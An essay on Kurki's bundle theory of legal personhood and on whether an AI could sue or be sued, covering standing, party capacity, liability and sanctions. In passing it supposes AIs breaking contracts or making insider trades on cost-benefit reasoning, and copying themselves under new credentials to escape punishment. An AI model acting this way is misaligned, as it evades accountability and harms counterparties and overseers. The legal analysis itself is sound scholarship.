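# Visa Kurki's remedy incidents of legal personhood, and whether an AI could sue or be sued

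## What Kurki means by a legal person

Legal personhood is the status of those who own things, make contracts and appear in court on their own account. Western legal systems give it mainly to natural persons, who are human beings who have been born, and to artificial persons, such as companies and states. An AI system belongs to neither group, and the usual view is that it could sue or be sued only if it were a legal person.

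The value of that answer depends on how "legal person" is defined. If it means anything that can be a party to a lawsuit, the answer is true but uninformative. If it means anything with a legal right, a statute against cruelty to robots might make every household robot a legal person, even if no robot could bring a case under it. In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), the Finnish legal philosopher Visa Kurki argues that the definition most lawyers use is wrong, and he replaces it with a list of separate legal positions, including the ability to come before a court. In the book's chapter on AI, "The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences," he offers a structure for the debate over whether AIs should be legal persons, without joining it.

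### Rights, duties and one debt

Most definitions of a legal person mention rights, but lawyers use the word "right" for several different things, as the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld pointed out in 1913. Theorists in the English-speaking world usually start from his analysis. Kurki uses the example of a debt in *Legal Personhood* (2023), a short book that restates and updates his theory. If Maria owes Ali money, Maria has a duty to pay and Ali has a claim-right to the payment. A claim-right matches a duty that someone else owes to the right-holder, and neither exists without the other. Many things that people call rights have no matching duty. Jane may have a "right" to look at her neighbour's garden from her window, but the neighbour doesn't owe her a view and can put up a tall fence. Hohfeld called a bare permission like Jane's a privilege.

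Ali can also waive the debt, so that Maria owes him nothing, or go to court over it. In doing either, he exercises competence, the legal power to administer one's own affairs without a representative. If Ali were a baby who had inherited the right to be repaid, Maria would still have to pay, but he would need a guardian to waive the debt or sue for him.

The baby's case also shows a disagreement about what claim-rights are. On the interest theory, Ali has a right at any age because Maria's duty serves his interests, as getting money is normally good for him. On the will theory, he has a right only if he can choose to enforce or waive Maria's duty. A baby can't, so a strict will theorist has to deny that he has a right, while a softer one counts his guardian's choices as his. The theories also disagree about animals, because a dog has an interest in not suffering but can't waive a duty. Kurki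 adds to the interest theory that a right-holder must have ultimate value, meaning that it matters for its own sake. A law against damaging paintings therefore doesn't create a duty owed to the paintings.

### The Orthodox View

Kurki calls the standard definition the Orthodox View. On it, a legal person is whatever holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties. It comes in several versions, and Kurki picks out these as the most important:

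- **Rights-or-Duties:** a legal person holds at least one right or bears at least one duty.
- **Rights-and-Duties:** a legal person must have both.
- **Capacity-for-Rights:** a legal person has the legal capacity to hold rights or bear duties, whether or not it has any yet.
- **Legal-Persons-as-Rights-and-Duties:** the legal person *is* the set of rights and duties. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held this most strictly. For him the human being belonged to biology, and the person was an array of norms that lawyers attribute to the human being.

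The choice between versions can matter in court. In 2014 a New York appeals court rejected a case that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, had brought on behalf of a chimpanzee. The court reasoned that legal persons have both rights and duties and that chimpanzees can't bear duties. The group replied that many of the scholars the court cited accept the Rights-or-Duties version. The court's reasoning also implies that babies aren't legal persons, since they can't bear legal responsibilities either, and no one wants to accept that conclusion.

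The capacity version dominates in the civil-law countries of continental Europe. "Capacity" there means a status that the legal system confers, not an ability, and newborns have it. Kurki thinks the idea works well in private law, where people gain rights through contracts and other dealings, but badly elsewhere. A legislature can protect someone by making it a crime to kill her, without first declaring that she can hold rights in criminal law. He asks us to imagine Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She has the capacity for rights in the private-law sense, but it would be odd to call her a legal person without qualification.

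### The discrepancy argument

Kurki's main objection is that the Orthodox View clashes with things that lawyers already believe about who is a person. Against the Rights-or-Duties version, the argument runs like this:

1. A legal person is anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty.
2. On modern theories of rights, animals hold some legal rights today, and slaves in the United States before the Civil War held some too.
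3. Lawyers class animals as nonpersons, and they classed slaves the same way.
4. So holding a legal right cannot be what makes something a legal person.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Most legal systems forbid people to inflict needless suffering on animals, and on the interest theory this duty gives the animals a claim-right. A will theorist can deny that, but slaves could appeal against criminal convictions, which looks like a right even on the will theory. A strict will theory also leaves babies without rights, though everyone classes them as persons. Defining a person by the capacity for rights, rather than by rights themselves, doesn't obviously help, since anything that holds a right can presumably hold one.

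In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki applies the same argument to robots. He imagines a society that comes to think its humanoid household robots feel pain, and whose legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty. If the robots have ultimate value, they now hold claim-rights. Kurki doubts that this makes them legal persons, for the same reason that holding claim-rights doesn't make dogs legal persons. The robots would likely qualify if nobody could own them any longer and they had wide protections, such that trying to shut one down would count as attempted homicide.

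The argument shows only that the Orthodox View, the theories of rights, and the list of who counts as a person don't fit together, so one could give up the list instead of the Orthodox View. Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021) pursue this point in *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, asking what part values play in choosing the list. Johan Hermansson (2023), in *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood*, a Lund University paper, accepts the argument but calls it weak. He thinks that if representatives may exercise rights and carry out duties for others, the conflict is limited to marginal cases, chiefly slaves before the Civil War and American trusts for the benefit of pets. He adds cases from Swedish law, where a limited company can in certain circumstances hold rights and bear duties before it is registered and becomes a legal person.

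That seems too quick for at least one common pairing. Under the interest theory and the Rights-or-Duties version together, every animal protected by a welfare statute is a legal person, which is hardly a marginal result. Anyone asking about AI systems is also already asking about a marginal case.

### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki models his replacement, the Bundle Theory, on a well-known account of ownership. On that account, owning a house means holding many separate positions, such as the right to live in it, let it, sell it and keep others out. A landlord with a tenant has temporarily given up some of these but still owns the house. According to Kurki, legal personhood works in a similar way. It consists of separable incidents, and an entity can lack some of them and still be a legal person. Philosophers call this a cluster property, meaning one that depends on a weighted list of criteria,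 none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own.

Kurki divides the incidents mainly into passive ones, which a baby can have because they require no ability to act, and active ones, which require some agency. He further divides the passive incidents into substantive incidents, which determine what others owe the entity, and remedy incidents, which determine what can happen in law when someone violates those duties.

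| Group | Incident | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive passive | Fundamental protections | Others must respect the entity's life, liberty and body |
| Substantive passive | Capacity to benefit from special rights | Particular people can owe it particular things, for instance under a contract in its name |
| Substantive passive | Capacity to own property | Things can belong to it |
| Substantive passive | Insusceptibility to being owned | It cannot belong to anyone |
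| Remedy | Standing | It can have a case of its own before courts and officials |
| Remedy | Victim status in criminal law | A court can treat it as the victim of a crime |
| Remedy | Capacity to undergo legal harms | Harm to it can make the wrongdoer liable to compensate it |
| Active | Legal competences | It can administer its other incidents without a representative, for example by entering a contract |
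| Active | Onerous legal personhood | It answers for its own conduct in criminal law, tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and elsewhere |

A baby has all seven passive incidents, and a sane adult normally has all nine incidents. Companies have all or most of them. Kurki's theory improves on the Orthodox View in the in-between cases. American slaves were property and had few of the passive incidents, but courts could convict them of crimes, so they had onerous legal personhood but little else. The theory can account for that combination and for women's slow progress towards full legal personhood, both of which a yes-or-no definition handles badly.

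On the Orthodox View, everything that isn't a legal person is a legal thing. Kurki instead defines a thing as something that people can own, which leaves room for entities that are neither persons nor things. The outlaws of medieval England and Sweden, for example, had lost their rights, but no one could own them.

### Fasel's simpler rival

Kurki admits that his account is much more complicated than the Orthodox View, and one way to attack it is to find a simpler one that does the same job. In *Shaving Ockham*, Raffael Fasel (2021) proposes that a legal person is a holder of *fundamental* rights. By these he means rights that protect a being's basic interests, that other people's interests can't easily override, and that give the holder or a representative standing to enforce them in court. He argues that the American animal-rights lawyers Steven Wise and Gary Francione had this idea in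 mind, and that Kurki misreads them as defenders of the Orthodox View. Both lawyers accept that animals already have some thin legal rights under welfare statutes, but want something stronger.

The proposal holds up well against the discrepancy argument. Animals have, and slaves had, thin rights but no fundamental ones, while babies have human rights like everyone else. Companies fit less well. Fasel says they hold some fundamental rights in many jurisdictions, such as the right to property, whereas Kurki observes that European companies are typically not subjects of fundamental-rights law.

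Fasel's account raises a further difficulty for questions about lawsuits, because he builds standing into his definition of a fundamental right and sets duties aside. A legal person in his sense can therefore sue by definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether anyone could sue it. Kurki's list separates suing from being sued, a distinction we need in order to ask whether an AI could be a defendant.

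### How fuzzy can a legal person be?

Another complaint is that a cluster has no clear boundary. Kurki concedes this. He doesn't say how many incidents are enough, and he counts the Orthodox View's relatively clear boundary among its strengths. This may not matter much to a judge, who will be asked whether a particular entity can bring a particular claim and can answer without deciding whether it is a person overall.

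Hermansson thinks the problem goes deeper. If no incident is necessary, knowing that something is a legal person doesn't let a lawyer conclude that it has standing, can own property, or has any other particular incident. This is a real drawback. Suppose a statute declared an AI system "a legal person" without further detail. Lawyers would want to infer a set of consequences from the phrase, but on the Bundle Theory they could infer only that the system probably has many of the incidents.

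He also argues that the cluster account misdescribes existing law. Every legal person he can find has at least some form of standing, the capacity to own property and the capacity to benefit from special rights. The possible counterexamples are a few apes and monkeys that courts in Argentina and Ecuador have recognised, but the courts called them "subjects of law" instead of using the usual Spanish terms for legal persons. Hermansson would therefore give the concept a fixed core with a variable bundle around it. The core consists of what an entity needs to function in property law, broadly understood: the ability to acquire, hold and transfer property, liability for broken agreements and for damage to others' property, and the procedural means to protect all this. Protection of life and criminal responsibility belong to the variable part.

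The fact that every legal person so far has had a particular incident does not by itself make that incident necessary for legal personhood. For example, every legal person might have standing only because legislatures have had no reason to create one without it. Hermansson anticipates this objection and replies that a legal person with rights that nobody could ever enforce would have no evident purpose. This reply is fairly convincing for standing but less so for property, because it is easy to imagine an animal or a robot that has strong protections and a guardian who can go to court for it, but owns nothing.

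### Legal subjects and legal persons

Kurki partly agrees with defenders of the simpler definition. He distinguishes legal persons from legal subjects. A legal subject is any holder of rights or duties, and he accepts that something like the Orthodox View is correct about legal subjects. Animals protected by a welfare statute are already legal subjects, and so are the robots under the Robot Welfare Act. Legal personhood requires more than holding rights or duties, and the Bundle Theory is a theory of legal personhood only.

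Kurki adds that an entity can be a subject of one area of law but not another, and can be a subject in different ways. A baby can be a party to a contract and to a lawsuit over it, which makes her a passive subject of contract law. An adult can also decide to sign and to sue. A dog can't do any of these things, though other areas of law protect it.

The distinction was already in the 2019 book, and Fasel wasn't persuaded. In civil-law countries "legal subject" and "legal person" are near synonyms, so Kurki is asking lawyers there to change how they use the terms. Fasel prefers to say there are several kinds of legal personhood, perhaps with no feature common to all. He cites a 2020 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decision on a citizens' initiative for primate rights, in which the court found that the Civil Code's definition of a person doesn't govern every area of Swiss law. He also notes that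 Kurki was willing to describe a chimpanzee who won a habeas corpus case, a challenge to unlawful detention, as a legal person for that purpose only. The disagreement looks mostly verbal, since both think an entity can have a legal status in one field of law that it lacks in another, and they differ over what to call it.

Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, complains that Kurki's book leaves out what the general concept of a legal person is for. The best reply available to Kurki is that the concept is worth keeping because the incidents depend on one another in practice in Western legal systems. Fasel reports this reply but finds it incomplete. For instance, an AI system that had standing but couldn't own property could win a claim for damages but would have no way to keep the money.

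## The remedy incidents, and what suing and being sued require

The law can forbid people to harm something without giving it, or anyone acting for it, a way to complain. A tenant can take her landlord to court for neglecting repairs he owes her. If he neglects his dog, the state may prosecute him, but in most places nobody can sue him in the dog's name. Kurki's remedy incidents, which apply once someone has violated an entity's substantive incidents, capture this difference.

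### The three incidents

According to Folková (2024), whose article *Beyond Dualism(s)* builds on Kurki's 2019 book, Kurki divides standing, the ability to have a case of one's own, into two aspects. An entity has invested standing if the legal system treats one of its entitlements as enforceable in court. The other aspect is the competence to choose for itself whether to enforce the entitlement. A baby has only invested standing, since someone else must make that choice.

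Standing is therefore only partly passive, although Kurki lists it among the passive incidents. Choosing to sue falls under legal competence, which Folková, following Kurki, describes as the competence to perform "acts-in-the-law". These are acts, such as signing a lease, that change legal relations because the person performing them intends that change. A driver who crashes into a shop window also changes her legal relations, since she now owes the shopkeeper money, but her debt does not arise from an intention to owe it.

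The capacity to undergo legal harms is narrower than the capacity to be hurt or damaged. An entity has it if tort law treats damage to the entity as the entity's own loss, so that the wrongdoer may have to compensate the entity itself. A Virginia statute gives delivery robots travelling along a pavement all the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian in the same circumstances. The philosopher David Gunkel takes this wording literally, but Kurki doubts that the robots hold any rights. He thinks the wording can be read as shorthand that saves the legislature from repeating the pedestrian rules, and he notes that the same code also refers to the rights of electric bicycles. He adds that a driver who ran over a delivery robot would presumably have to compensate its owner. The damage would then count as the owner's loss rather than as a legal harm to the robot.

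Victim status belongs to criminal law, where the state usually brings the case and the victim's role depends on local rules. Nordic lawyers call the victim "the one who owns the case", and the status carries its own rights in the proceedings, such as the right to demand punishment. After a homicide, certain members of the dead person's family typically hold this status.

### Mari and Solveig

Kurki illustrates how the incidents fit together with the example of an infant, Mari, whose right to bodily integrity is infringed. Suppose a drunk driver hits her pram and breaks her leg. The driver has violated the protection of her body, which is a substantive incident. Because Mari can undergo legal harms, the broken leg counts as her loss, and the driver may have to compensate her as well as her parents. Because she has standing, a representative can sue the driver in her name. If the offence is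 serious enough, she may also be the victim of a crime that the state prosecutes.

Mari's representative chooses for her whether to sue, instructs the lawyer and negotiates any settlement. The claim and the money still belong to Mari, because infants can own property.

Kurki compares her with Solveig, a name he reuses here for an ordinary adult under nobody's guardianship. If the same driver hits Solveig, she has the same three remedy incidents as Mari. But Solveig can decide for herself whether to sue, and she is responsible for her own conduct, so she would have to answer for it if she were the drunk driver. Both differences come from the active incidents. An entity can therefore have a full set of remedies without being able to act, provided someone else may act for it.

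### Animals, pet trusts and slaves

A cow protected by a welfare statute has some of the protection Mari has, but none of her remedies. In his analysis of Finnish criminal law, Kurki counts animals, along with natural persons, artificial persons and foetuses, as "protectees", entities whose interests the law protects in a way that gives them rights. But if a farmer starves the cow, only the authorities can act, and if a stranger injures it, the farmer claims for the loss of his property. Campaigners have tried to change this by bringing lawsuits in animals' names.

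Pet trusts are less clear. Some American states let people leave money in a trust with a pet as the beneficiary. Lawyers typically understand these trusts as ownership, so Kurki thinks one may argue that some pets can already own property. He adds that ownership tends to bring other incidents. If a dog owns money, someone may be able to go to court to protect its property rights, which would give the dog standing. The dog may also have a claim for compensation if someone violates those rights, which would give it a capacity to undergo legal harms. That capacity would be very limited, because the law would treat stealing from the trust as a harm to the dog but still not kicking it.

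It is doubtful how much of this standing is the dog's own. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, a person appointed by the trust or a court enforces a pet trust. This person could be seen as the dog's representative, like Mari's guardian, or as holding her own power to make the trustee follow the trust's terms. In the second case, the dog has no more standing than the cow. Kurki's suggestion works only if that person is the dog's representative, and the existence of the trust doesn't establish that.

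Slaves in the American South before the Civil War were in almost the opposite position to the dog. They could not legally own anything, and if a stranger injured a slave, generally only the owner could sue for the loss. Yet a slave's right to appeal against a criminal conviction looks like a limited form of standing, because the court was hearing the slave's own objection. Slaves had this right as defendants, and it did not help a slave whom someone else had wronged. A legal system can thus let someone into court mainly to punish them. As Kurki explains in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, slaves were held criminally liable to protect slave owners and third parties from their crimes, not for the slaves' own sake.

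### Where being sued fits in

The slave's case also shows that an entity can be a defendant with almost no remedy incidents. Kurki's remedy incidents don't include a capacity to be sued, because they all concern what can happen when someone wrongs the entity. No other incident on his list has that name. The defendant's position appears in a grid that he added in *Legal Personhood*.

The grid sorts the positions an entity can have within one area of law. It keeps the division between passive and active positions and adds a second, between substantive positions, which concern the rights and duties themselves, and procedural positions, which concern the proceedings about them. Kurki fills in the grid for contract law and Finnish criminal law.

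| Area and aspect | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law, substantive | Can be party to a contract | Can enter contracts oneself; can bear contractual duties |
| Contract law, procedural | Can be party to a lawsuit over a contract | Can choose, for example, to sue to enforce a contract |
| Finnish criminal law, substantive | Criminal law protects one's interests | Can be criminally liable; can consent to what would otherwise be a crime |
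| Finnish criminal law, procedural | Can have the procedural status of victim; can be a suspect or defendant, and be convicted | Can make decisions in the proceedings, such as demanding punishment or pleading guilty |

Kurki classifies being a criminal defendant as passive, which he expects will surprise some readers. He reasons that under Finnish law, a court can convict someone who is of unsound mind during the trial, as long as he was of sound mind when he committed the crime. The defendant therefore needed agency to commit the crime but doesn't need it to be tried.

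The same holds in contract law. If Mari's guardian buys something in her name and doesn't pay, the seller can sue Mari, and the guardian has to handle the case. Kurki says an infant can incur contractual duties this way, and her representative carries them out. The grid places bearing such duties on the active side, so "bearing" them has to mean being personally answerable for them.

"Being sued" therefore covers several legal positions. Being a party to a lawsuit and being a criminal defendant are both passive and procedural. Liability for one's own conduct is onerous legal personhood, an active incident. It may be possible to sue an entity that lacks standing to bring a claim of its own.

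### Standing, party capacity and cause of action

Lawyers add to the confusion when they speak loosely of "standing to sue or be sued". American courts distinguish at least three requirements, and a case can fail on any of them.

Constitutional standing concerns the plaintiff's stake in the dispute. The US Constitution limits federal courts to actual cases and controversies, and the Supreme Court has taken this to mean that a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court could remedy. The philosopher Eileen John (2023), in *Law, Fiction, and Moral Standing*, sums up the requirement as harm and the potential for redress. A citizen who is merely angry that the government has broken the law usually fails this test. A defendant doesn't have to pass it to be sued.

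Party capacity is the ability to be a plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit. In federal courts, Rule 17(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure mostly leaves capacity to other bodies of law. For an individual acting on her own behalf, capacity depends on the law of her home state or country. A corporation's capacity depends on the law under which it was organised, and that of most other entities depends on the law of the state where the court sits. Partnerships and other unincorporated associations that lack capacity under that state's law can still sue or be sued in their common name to enforce a right under federal law. Lack of capacity can block an otherwise good claim. In many states, someone beaten by a police officer has to sue the city rather than the police department, because the department has no legal existence apart from the city.

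A cause of action is a legal ground for a claim. If a bakery loses half its customers to a new supermarket, its owner has suffered a loss that money would make up for, and she can appear in court. But competing fairly for customers isn't a legal wrong, so she has no cause of action.

Kurki's "standing" is broader than the American doctrine of that name. For a court to enforce an entitlement in an entity's name, the entity must have party capacity and the law must provide some ground for the claim. A ruling that an animal or a machine has constitutional standing is therefore not enough for Kurki's incident, because the claim could still fail for lack of capacity or a cause of action.

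### Defendants that are not legal persons

Some entities can sue or be sued even though the law doesn't officially class them as persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a paper on how the law might place duties directly on AI systems, mentions American bankruptcy estates and unincorporated associations, which also have separate pools of assets. On the Bundle Theory, whether the law calls an entity a person matters less than which legal positions it holds. An association that keeps its own assets and litigates in its own name already has, at least in practice, something close to several of Kurki's incidents.

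The same paper points out that an ordinary partnership in the United Kingdom can sue and be sued in the firm's name. In England, at least, the name is mostly a convenience, because the partners are personally liable for the firm's debts and a judgment against the firm is in effect a judgment against them. Party capacity can therefore be little more than a way of holding other people liable.

In actions against property, which lawyers call actions *in rem*, the named defendant is an object. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) mention *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and a 1941 case against several dozen packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". They argue that the law gives no standing to wine or powders. Naming the goods lets a court decide who may have them when the owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling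 binds everyone with an interest in them.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) offers a bolder interpretation of *in rem* actions against ships. In its account, maritime law personifies the vessel because ships can do immense damage while their owners are far away and hard to hold to account. Personification gives courts a defendant they can always sanction, and the paper proposes treating some AI agents the same way. *The Law-Following AI Framework* takes a middle position, in which liability attaches to the ship itself without making it a person.

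The middle position fits the law best. Alexander and colleagues are right about the wine, but American courts have occasionally held a ship liable when its owner was not. In a case from the 1860s, the steamship *China* caused a collision while under the control of a pilot the law required it to take on, and the Supreme Court let the claimants recover from the ship. So a ship's liability isn't always a stand-in for its owner's. Still, a ship has none of the remedy incidents. If another vessel rams it, the claim belongs to the owner. It also owns nothing it could use to pay a claim. A court can arrest the ship and sell it, which makes the ship both the defendant and the asset. A claimant who proceeds against the ship alone can therefore recover no more than the value of the ship or of the security posted for its release.

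### What each side of a lawsuit needs

Kurki doesn't set out conditions for suing or being sued. The two checklists below are an inference from his incidents and his grid, with party capacity spelled out separately for the defendant. To sue, an entity needs:

1. **A recognised harm.** The law must treat the injury, or the breach of a right, as the entity's own loss and not just its owner's.
2. **Standing in Kurki's broad sense.** A court must be willing to hear the claim in the entity's name, which in an American federal court means satisfying the rules on constitutional standing, party capacity and cause of action.
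3. **Someone competent to decide.** Either the entity itself or a representative must have the legal power to bring the claim, settle it or drop it.

Owning property isn't on this list because a claimant may want only an order that someone stop doing something. To receive damages, the claimant must also be able to own them or have someone hold them on its behalf.

For a lawsuit against an entity to have any effect, the requirements are:

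1. **Party capacity.** The claimant must be able to name the entity as a defendant.
2. **A duty or liability.** The law must hold the entity answerable for something, whether for its own conduct or, as with Mari's contract, for a commitment that a representative made in its name.
3. **Assets or another sanction.** The court must be able to do something to the entity, or take something from it, if it loses.

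An entity can meet the requirements for suing but not those for being sued, or the reverse. Mari meets all the requirements for suing, but nobody could hold her liable for an accident she caused from her pram. The *China* met the requirements for being sued but couldn't have sued anyone.

The last requirement is the most contentious for AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the ability to enforce meaningful consequences as the most significant attribute of personhood, and argues that AI systems can't readily face such consequences because they have no humanlike bodies or feelings for punishment to affect. Kurki's chapter on AI contains a reply to this argument. An AI that pursues goals would avoid conduct likely to get it disabled, because being disabled would thwart those goals, and it wouldn't need to feel anything or care about itself to do so.

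That may be a good answer for criminal law, where deterrence is one of the main reasons to punish, but it helps a private claimant much less. Switching off a machine that has injured someone doesn't pay her hospital bills. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* therefore makes the ability to own property a condition of holding an AI liable in tort.

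## Could an AI be sued?

*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* separates three contexts in which people ask whether an AI should be a legal person. In the ultimate-value context, the question is whether an AI matters for its own sake and so deserves some of the protection children have. In the responsibility context, the question is whether an AI should be held responsible for harm it causes, and the main incident is onerous legal personhood. The commercial context is about buying, selling and making contracts, for which an AI would need special rights, ownership and legal competences.

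Lawsuits against AIs would mostly concern responsibility and commerce. An AI that had ultimate value but couldn't act could be a legal person like an infant, and it wouldn't be liable for accidents either. On Kurki's view, an AI without ultimate value can be a legal person only because it can bear duties or manage legal affairs, but it doesn't have to understand what it is doing. It makes sense for a supplier to contract with an AI if the supplier can rely on the AI to adjust its behaviour after agreeing, even if the AI experiences nothing when it agrees.

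### Mary and Mary Inc.

Anyone who wins a lawsuit needs to know which assets can be used to pay the judgment. Kurki approaches this through the legal platform, a named bundle of rights and duties through which an entity acts in law. Suppose Mary founds a company, Mary Inc., and is its only shareholder. She now controls two platforms, her own and the company's. The rights and duties within a platform are integrated, so if Mary breaks a contract she made personally, she can lose her house. The two platforms are separate, so she doesn't normally have to pay the company's debts.

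Writers on AI often ask whether the law should treat an AI system as a tool, a representative or a legal person. Suppose an AI leaves an important clause out of a contract it drafts for its owner. If the AI is a tool, like a word processor, the contract most likely binds the owner, who may be able to sue the programmer. If it is a representative that has exceeded its authority, the contract may not be valid. If it is a legal person, it supposedly has rights and duties of its own.

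Kurki finds this list too crude because it confuses whose assets are at stake with who makes the final decision. A teenager may own money that her father's creditors can't claim, while her father still has some control over how she spends it. Her platform is separate from his, but she isn't independent. In 2023, Kurki also distinguished independence in making decisions from independence in answering for harm. An AI's status can therefore vary in whether its platform is separate, whether it makes decisions independently, and whether it answers for harm independently.

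| Dimension | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness | Unity: the AI has no platform of its own | Partial separation: the AI's platform is partly separate, and someone can revoke it | Total separation: the platform is completely separate and irrevocable |
| Independency of competences | Assimilation: the law treats the AI's transactions as its owner's or operator's | Dependency: someone can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts afterwards | Independency: nobody supervises the AI's transactions |
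| Independency of responsibility | Assimilation: the law treats anything the AI does as its owner's or operator's act | Partial responsibility: the AI answers for some of the harm it causes | Full responsibility: the AI answers in virtually all cases |

Even an AI with full legal responsibility might not be liable for every harm it caused. The law could still require fault, and if someone misled the AI into causing harm, that person could be liable instead, as happens when someone misleads an adult.

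### From trading software to a company without members

A bank's trading software is at the lowest level throughout. It may trade shares faster than any human could follow, but it does so in the bank's name and with the bank's money. The bank is bound by the software's trades, and anyone with a complaint about one sues the bank.

If the software were the bank's representative, its competences would be dependent, and the bank could escape some contracts that the software had no authority to make. The other party might then want compensation from the software itself. The software could pay only if it could own property, which would give it a partly separate platform.

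The bank could also set up a subsidiary and put an AI in charge of it. The bank wouldn't be responsible for the subsidiary's debts, but it could end the arrangement whenever it liked, so the separation would be partial. The AI's competences would be dependent if a board could cancel large trades, and independent if the bank stayed out of individual decisions. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* compares this with the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could let a slave use for business. The owner received title to whatever the slave acquired and was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the value of the fund. He could take the fund back at will.

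The American law professor Shawn Bayern went further in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), where he described a way to remove the owner altogether:

1. Someone founds a limited liability company and becomes its only member.
2. The founder signs an agreement under which the company has no board and does whatever an AI decides. Contracts can already make obligations depend on almost anything, such as the temperature on a given day, so Bayern thinks they can depend on an algorithm's output too.
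3. The founder withdraws. A uniform act on such companies lets them exist without members for up to ninety days, for instance after a sole owner's death. Bayern reads this limit as a default rule that the founder can waive, so the company can continue indefinitely.

Kurki treats this company as a thought experiment and sets aside whether Bayern has the law right. The last step is open to challenge, because a rule meant for emergencies like a death is a weak basis for a company that never has members again. A court might also doubt that an agreement can keep governing a company once everyone who made it has left, and a legislature could make the limit mandatory. American law may not currently allow such companies.

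Kurki thinks the AI would have full legal personhood only through the memberless company, because one of the incidents is not being owned. The subsidiary's owner can revoke the arrangement, so the subsidiary extends the owner's legal personhood. Kurki likewise denies that one-person companies are legal persons in their own right, because Mary Inc. just gives Mary a second platform. Under the Orthodox View, by contrast, the subsidiary's AI would be a legal person, since it can decide whether to sue over a debt and has duties distinct from the owner's. Kurki also thinks a slave who somehow gained complete and irrevocable control of a company would be a legal person, although her legal name would be the company's and she couldn't marry.

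One could object that in Bayern's scenario the legal person is the company, not the AI. Kurki can reply that the company is the platform through which the AI acts. The difference would hardly matter to a claimant, who would sue the company and collect from its bank account. If a newer AI later took over, the company would still owe her the money.

### A $5 million loss

Suppose an AI runs a chain of cold stores and lets $5 million worth of a wholesaler's vaccines spoil. The business has $1 million, its owner (if it has one) has another $20 million, and nobody has insurance. The wholesaler has a good claim against whoever the law treats as running the stores.

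| Separateness | Whom the wholesaler sues | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Unity | The owner | The full $5 million, since the business's money is the owner's money |
| Partial separation | The AI-run company | $1 million, unless it has separate grounds for a claim against the owner |
| Total separation | The memberless company | $1 million, with no owner to pursue for the rest |

Under partial separation, a court might "pierce the corporate veil" and let the wholesaler collect from the owner's assets, typically because the owner had used the company for fraud or injustice. The wholesaler might also sue the owner for carelessness, for instance if the owner had ignored warnings that the AI misread thermometers. Under total separation, the wholesaler could bring this kind of claim only against the founder or developer. If that claim failed, the wholesaler would bear $4 million of the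 loss.

Whether the AI makes decisions independently doesn't change these sums. A company with $1 million can't pay more just because a human board approved what the AI did. The sums can change, however, depending on whether the AI's responsibility is independent of its owner's. If the law treated the AI's mistake as the owner's own act, the wholesaler could claim the full $5 million from the owner, even though the AI had a separate platform. A legislature could therefore let AIs trade through limited companies without limiting their owners' liability for the harm the AIs cause.

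### Can punishing an AI work?

Kurki sees problems with what he calls the "angelic ideal", which is to avoid the question of punishment by requiring designers to build AIs that never break the law. A designer could refuse and build an AI that treats a fine as one more cost. An AI could also be mistaken about what the law requires.

Even a breach of contract can be useful. Kurki imagines a small hotel that has promised a room to a family of four when a party of twelve asks to book the whole building. The owner can't contact the family, so he moves them to a place across the road at a 30 per cent discount. He has broken the contract, but everyone is better off, and the creator of an AI that manages a hotel might want it to do the same.

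A sanction can deter an AI that weighs costs against benefits. Suppose an insider trade would earn an AI $1 million, with a one-in-ten chance of detection. A $15 million fine turns the expected gain into an expected loss of $500,000, so the trade isn't worth making. But if the AI's platform holds only $1 million before the trade, the most it can lose is that money and the profit. The trade then has an expected gain of $800,000, so the AI has good reason to make it. Limited assets therefore weaken deterrence as well as compensation.

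Non-monetary sanctions may help here. Besides disabling an AI, Kurki mentions reprogramming it, destroying it, or making it work for a particular purpose as a kind of forced labour. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that autonomous weapons could leave nobody responsible for civilian deaths, because it is impossible to punish the weapons themselves. Kurki replies that punishing an AI can make sense as deterrence even if it doesn't as retribution.

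This reply works only if the AI takes legal consequences into account and can't easily escape them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that an agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the people behind a "phoenix company" abandon an indebted firm and start again under another name. If an AI's only goal is for a task to get done, the threat of destroying one copy may not deter it, because another copy could finish the task. The paper suggests giving agents lasting identities and requiring that each one have substantial money at stake.

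### Shielding the people behind the AI

Even if sanctions on AIs work, they might let someone else avoid liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this worry in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). Chesterman develops it in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) with the example of "electronic persons", a status the European Parliament suggested in 2017 for the most sophisticated robots. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, and the car might own nothing.

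Chesterman thinks the analogy with companies, which also limit liability, fails because a company's decisions ultimately trace back to human beings. With AI, engineers could build autonomy into a system and then disclaim control over it. He would rather make AI systems traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against harm. He also doesn't think commerce needs AI personhood, since American legislation on electronic transactions already validates contracts that software makes on someone's behalf.

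The objection is strong when the AI's liability replaces someone else's, but much weaker when it is added to theirs. The wholesaler in the vaccine case loses nothing if it can sue both the AI's platform and the owner, and Kurki accepts that programmers and owners can also be responsible, for instance if they intentionally create AIs that commit crimes. Owners can already shield themselves without AI personhood by putting an AI in an ordinary company with $1 million in it. Chesterman himself would allow companies for AI systems, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and the usual rules apply. The main danger is therefore that the only defendant available to sue has too little money, whether or not the law calls that defendant a person.

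### Agents without owners

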